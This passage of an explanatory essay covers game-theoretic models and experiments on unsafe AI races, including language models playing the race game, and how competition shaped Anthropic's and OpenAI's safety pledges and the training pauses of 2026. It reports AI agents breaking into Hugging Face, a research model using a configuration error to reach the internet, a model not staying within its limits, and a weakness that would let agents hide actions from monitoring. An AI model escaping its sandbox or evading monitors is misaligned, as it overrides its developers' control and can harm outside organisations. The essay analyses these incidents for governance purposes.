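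1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Between the two thresholds of setback risk, unsafe development spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off. At a risk of 60%, in an even mix of safe and unsafe developers, the unsafe ones get an average payoff of 45 and the safe ones 25. Once all developers are unsafe, each gets 30, but each would get 50 if all were safe. Adding developers who start out safe and then copy their rival doesn't change the thresholds. This strategy, tit for tat, could do well in Axelrod's long games despite losing a round, but in a short race for a single prize, a developer may already have lost by the time it sees its rival cut corners.

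Han and colleagues think that above the upper threshold, rules against unsafe development are unnecessary because setbacks already make it unprofitable. Below the lower threshold, they think such rules do harm because the racers would be better off taking the risk. But they measure welfare by the racers' average payoff. If a setback also hurt customers or bystanders, caution could be better for society even when the risk is much lower.

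The length of the race also matters. In the model's main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each step earns a developer 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize averages 100 a step, and success depends almost entirely on speed. If it takes a million steps, the prize averages 0.01 a step, and developers depend mainly on what they earn at each step. Safe developers then take over if unsafe ones suffer setbacks, or get caught, often enough. This may happen even where all the developers would have earned more by taking risks. So developers who expect a prize very soon are the most likely to abandon precautions, whether or not they are right about the date.

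### A race that people could play

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a model of this kind into a game. Two players each run a company and choose in every round between safe development, which moves the company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5. If both choose safe development, each gets 1 point for the round. If both choose unsafe development, each gets 2. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

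The game lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end gets 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. A winner who chose unsafe in any round may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe. A player who finishes behind cannot suffer a setback.

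For two players who never switch, the expected payoffs are easy to work out. If both are always safe, each gets half the prize plus 9 points, or 59. If one is always unsafe and the other always safe, the unsafe player collects 100 + 9 × 2.4, or 121.6, but keeps it only if there is no setback. When the maximum risk is 60%, that is worth about 49. The safe player gets 9 × 0.6, or about 5. Two unsafe players each collect 50 + 18, or 68, which is worth about 27 after the risk. The results for the three levels of risk in the experiment are:

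| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Unsafe against a safe rival** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Both unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Safe against an unsafe rival** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 60%, a player facing a safe rival earns 59 by being safe and 49 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, the player earns 5 by being safe and 27 by being unsafe. Two safe players therefore have no reason to change, unlike cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. Two unsafe players have no reason to change on their own either, though each would earn more than twice as much if both were safe. A player who doesn't know what the rival will do should choose safety only if there is at least a 68% chance that the rival will too. Both players can therefore stay unsafe because each fears the other will be unsafe, even if neither is greedy.

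Once players can switch between safe and unsafe play, always playing safe becomes a poor strategy. A rival can play unsafe in the first round and safe from then on, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race at 60% maximum risk, the rival's chance of a setback is one ninth of 60%, or about 7%. The rival's expected score is about 103 points, compared with 8.6 for the player who always plays safe.

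Fernández Domingos and Han used a model of imitation to see which of four strategies would spread. Two of them never switch. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one opens with safe and the other with unsafe. When payoffs strongly affect which strategies players copy, the favoured one changes with the maximum risk:

| Maximum risk | Most common strategy |
|---|---|
| **Below about 20%** | Always unsafe |
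| **About 20% to 60%** | Open unsafe, then copy the rival |
| **Above about 60%** | Open safe, then copy the rival |

The first change of strategy hardly alters how people develop, because two players who start unsafe and copy each other stay unsafe throughout. The second change alters it almost completely, because two players who start safe and copy each other stay safe.

When the risk of a setback is 90%, the loser can even expect more points than the winner. Suppose a player who starts safe and then copies its opponent meets one who is always unsafe. After the first round both are unsafe, and the copier stays half a step behind. In a nine-round race, the winner expects about 12 points after accounting for the risk of a setback, while the loser keeps nearly 17. This result depends on the rule that only winners suffer setbacks. A real company in second place could also cause an accident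 with a carelessly built system.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited players online and paid them £2 for every 100 points. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions. The first was that people would play unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The second was that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how often they played unsafe. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, players chose unsafe about 56% of the time at either level of risk, and those who preferred riskier gambles were no more likely to choose it. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose unsafe 64% of the time.

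They then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose unsafe after their rival had. In one of the simpler regressions, a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe had about a 70% chance after an unsafe move by the rival. Players who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to choose unsafe later.

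The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play, but the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (*p* = 0.113). For a player who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Simpler regressions showed no clear effect of position.

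The researchers looked for these patterns after the predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. Each move also depends on everything both players did earlier, so the regressions can't show that one move caused the next. The finding about the rival's last move is still believable, because it is strong and people often copy their partners in repeated games. If it is confirmed, a company's visible carelessness could make its competitors careless too, even if they weren't especially inclined to take risks.

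The theory predicted people's choices badly when it assumed that payoffs mattered a lot. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), the imitation model at its main setting predicts unsafe play in 99% of moves at 10% maximum risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People's rate of unsafe play never came near 2%. To match their behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation depend very little on success. At the best-fitting setting, a player comparing two strategies adopts one that earns 10 points more only about 52.5% of the time. That version gets the general pattern right, but mostly by assuming that people often choose at random. It gives little support to the idea that selection had favoured a particular strategy among them.

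The players were also individuals spending about twenty minutes on a website. A real company has engineers who may refuse to cut corners, as well as customers, insurers and regulators. But the people running it may gain billions, and most of the harm from their mistakes may fall on others. Players in the experiment bore the whole risk of their own unsafe choices, and they still made such choices more than half the time.

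### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with each model playing against itself. They measured how often players chose unsafe in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
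| **Three Gemini models** | 73% to 83% |

Players can behave very differently even when they make unsafe choices at similar average rates. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People differed much more from one another, and their choices changed much less with the risk. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about as often as people did on average, but it responded far less to its rival's previous choice.

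The models' choices in the game are a poor basis for ranking how safely they would run a company, because a model can give a sensible-looking answer without knowing who is winning. Pham and colleagues checked whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and could always look up the payoff for a round. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time, and a strategy's expected payoff only 17% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but the published check covers only Qwen.

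Qwen's choices also changed with details that should not matter to a player who understands the game. When Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and varied the story around the game, the share of unsafe moves shifted by up to 34 percentage points. The shifts occurred when P stood for safe, but not when Q did.

They also ran races with three to five companies, using two of OpenAI's small models. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily as companies were added. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. Armstrong and colleagues' model might lead one to expect a steady rise, but these figures are a poor test of it because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

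Under some instructions, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, and under others it took more when it was ahead. The second pattern may be weak evidence of how it responds to leading, because unsafe moves take a company further and so make it more likely to be in front. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners had played unsafe more often than losers.

Instructions had by far the largest effect. Pham and colleagues told models to play an executive, whom they described as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in every model they tested across the full range. People's own attitudes to risk had made no measurable difference. If companies hand such decisions to AI systems, the results may depend heavily on how cautious the companies tell them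 to be.

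## What competition did to AI developers' safety pledges

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful AI whenever it couldn't make that AI safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, partly because it did not expect its competitors to stop too. Yet later that year its rival OpenAI twice paused training on its newest models without waiting for other developers to pause. Companies copy, alter and abandon safety pledges much as they do other business practices, so competition may favour some pledges over others.

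### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted AI models into levels by how much harm they could do, loosely following the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger protections, for example against people stealing the model or using it to help build a biological weapon. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities each time the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods, grew fourfold. It promised to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the protections for that level were ready.

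Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. It did foresee loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement on the British government's proposals, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

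Anthropic first qualified its position on competitors in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It wrote that it might lower its required protections if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would also admit how dangerous AI had become overall and press the US government to regulate.

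OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. The clause lets OpenAI lower its protections in a particular area, such as biological weapons, once it has confirmed that a competitor has a dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

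These conditions are stricter than a plain right to match the competition. But both companies assume that one more dangerous model adds little danger, and whether this is true depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who can already get help from one unprotected model gains little from a second. But each company's system adds a separate chance that an AI escapes its developer's control. If two companies each run an independent 2% risk of this a year, the chance of at least one escape in a year is almost 4%.

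Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

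Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the second list alone. It made three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It is clearly ahead with a highly capable model** | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
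| **All competitors with such models have strong protections** | To match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary |
| **A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. None of the three promises requires a delay when the race is close and a rival is careless, which is when the original promise would have been hardest to keep. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

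### Which parts of the policy lasted

Anthropic dropped the promise in anticipation of a situation it feared, which it said had not yet arisen. No careful company had paused, fallen behind and failed, so this was not selection in the strict sense. Dafoe says governments also act in anticipation when they arm before an enemy attacks.

Other parts of the policy spread to competitors. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Some companies also began using classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers, to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had introduced its own stronger protections in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable.

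California, New York and the European Union then began requiring leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for these laws.

Companies kept the parts of their pledges that they could carry out whatever their rivals did. Publishing a risk assessment takes staff time, and running a classifier takes some computing power. But nobody could say in advance how long a pause would last, so there was no clear limit on how much a company could lose by pausing.

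Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the models were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials gave better evidence, but took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Some protections also seemed to be more than any single company could provide. A report from the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

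These problems would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors, though competition made some of them worse. A company without rivals could have waited for the laboratory results before building its next model. Competition is also a convenient reason for Anthropic to give, since the company also earns more by continuing, and outsiders cannot tell how much competition and revenue each influenced the decision.

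### The pauses of 2026

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said they would favour a pause if others joined. Semafor reported that both had suggested no company could slow down alone without some involvement from regulators. AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier" in July, but the first pauses came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month.

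In August OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also stopped its most advanced models from doing research work in which they could run code or reach the internet, and later restored a more restricted version. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

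OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

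The second pause lasted 11 days. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company also decided to train its most advanced models without internet access and gave them stored copies of web pages to practise on.

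The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that OpenAI was still training offline when it described its safeguards on 18 November. The company had also built a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pause was short, but at least one of the precautions that followed it had lasted seven weeks.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards in its live systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

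The pauses show that a leading company can stop on its own for a week or two without obvious harm to its position. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the January statements, that nobody can slow down alone. But it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic could have kept the promise it withdrew, which could have required a pause of many months while competitors released better models.

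The monitoring that OpenAI added may be a harder test than the two training pauses, which together took 25 days. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. If that applied to all the company's training, and computing power were what limited its progress, ten months' work would take twelve. OpenAI also has to keep up the monitoring after people have forgotten the incidents, whether or not its competitors do the same.

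### Why the companies held back

OpenAI may have paused because it feared a disaster that would harm everyone. In December it said it would rather give up building superintelligent AI than risk humanity losing control of its future, the news agency РБК-Україна (2026) reported. But its pauses seem to have been for fixing particular weaknesses, and it started again once it had dealt with them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop for good because further progress has become too dangerous.

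A company that thought a global disaster unlikely would still have reason to make such repairs, to avoid legal claims and damage to its reputation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them might sue, complain in public or take their business elsewhere. Both pauses followed escapes that outsiders learned about. That timing fits concern about lawsuits and reputation, but it fits fear of disaster equally well, because an escape also suggests that the company has less control than it thought.

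The US government probably put less pressure on developers, at least through direct orders. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme, set up in June, for officials to examine advanced models before release, and a later approach, announced in September, that President Trump called "self-policing". Companies may still restrain themselves, hoping to avoid stricter laws, but they would have less reason to if they became confident that no such laws were coming.

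OpenAI may also have felt able to stop because it was ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, described the company's new model, Astra, as the first to reach its highest danger level for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. A company with a new flagship product loses less from an 11-day pause than one whose customers are leaving. But outsiders don't know what OpenAI's competitors had in development, so they can't tell how secure OpenAI thought its lead was.

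A supporter of markets could give a simpler explanation, that customers want reliable products. A business that lets an agent pay its suppliers needs to know that the agent won't break into the suppliers' computers. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its limits was therefore a commercial fault as well as a danger, and a company could lose sales by releasing the model. If this is the main reason for restraint, competition favours careful developers, which gives the evidential reading some support.

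That explanation fits the shelved release better than the training pauses, because customers never use a model that is still in training. They also have less reason to care about harm that falls on strangers, as with the cloth from the dye works. A buyer can check much more easily whether an agent paid the right supplier than whether its developer could stop it in an emergency.

Several of these motives probably operated at once, and the record is too limited to separate them. It covers less than a year and only a few companies, which learned of each other's troubles as they happened. It would help to see how companies respond to a serious danger that appears just after a rival has overtaken them, or to one that has not become public, though outsiders would often not hear about the latter.

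### Whether slowing down helps the careless

Anthropic's February argument is the most serious objection to pausing alone. If careful companies stop, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may end up in more danger than if nobody had stopped. The argument is sound when the rival is much more careless and the careful company cannot influence it.

Suppose a careful company in the lead would run a 2% risk of catastrophe and its careless rival would run a 6% risk. If the careful company pauses and the rival pauses too, the risk falls to 1%. If the rival doesn't pause, it takes the lead and the risk rises to 6%. Pausing therefore reduces the expected risk only if the rival is more than 80% likely to pause too. If the rival would run a 3% risk rather than 6%, that threshold falls to 50%.

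The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company using the argument should have to show that its rivals are much less careful than it is and would not follow its example. Rivals adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months, which is some evidence against the second claim, though a pause is much harder to copy than a document.

Three companies could also each believe they are the most careful and continue for that reason, even if all three would have accepted a joint pause. A company's confidence in its own good character is therefore poor evidence that it should stay ahead, particularly when it profits from doing so.

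### Promises that depend on other companies

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, that the industry should coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries should cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the companies needed to slow the pace and said OpenAI would match that commitment.

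In this case, one company's promise to admit evaluators led a competitor to promise the same. This was easier than agreeing to stop training, because an evaluator takes up staff time and may learn secrets but does not by itself halt training. Evaluators could still make a later pause easier by telling each company whether the others had really stopped. Such information usually helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and inspectors once provided it for nuclear weapons.

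Within two weeks OpenAI published its principles for outside audits. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported that auditors would check the company's safety claims, main protections and tests for dangerous abilities, and would investigate serious incidents. They would also look at whether its training methods gave models an incentive to deceive people. OpenAI said it was already discussing trials with several organisations. That is progress, but it falls short of having evaluators at work inside the company.

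On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these requires a company to slow down. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

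According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories met government officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. At the time of the meeting, it was too early to tell whether they would keep these promises.

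Binding rules have so far dealt more with disclosure than with pauses. California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This makes their promises more credible but gives them a reason to promise less. Both companies keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the European Union's AI Act, while its *Preparedness Framework* can go further than the law requires.

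In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments were slow, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In September, OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in December. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and, before crossing each one, would have to show that their safeguards were good enough, so that careful companies would not lose business by waiting. The company said its own September pause had put it at some disadvantage to its competitors. Under its proposal, developers would first have to show that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before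 labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say exactly where the first threshold should lie or how a company would pass the check. Competitors would have to agree on both, and each would have an interest in a threshold that its own next model could pass.
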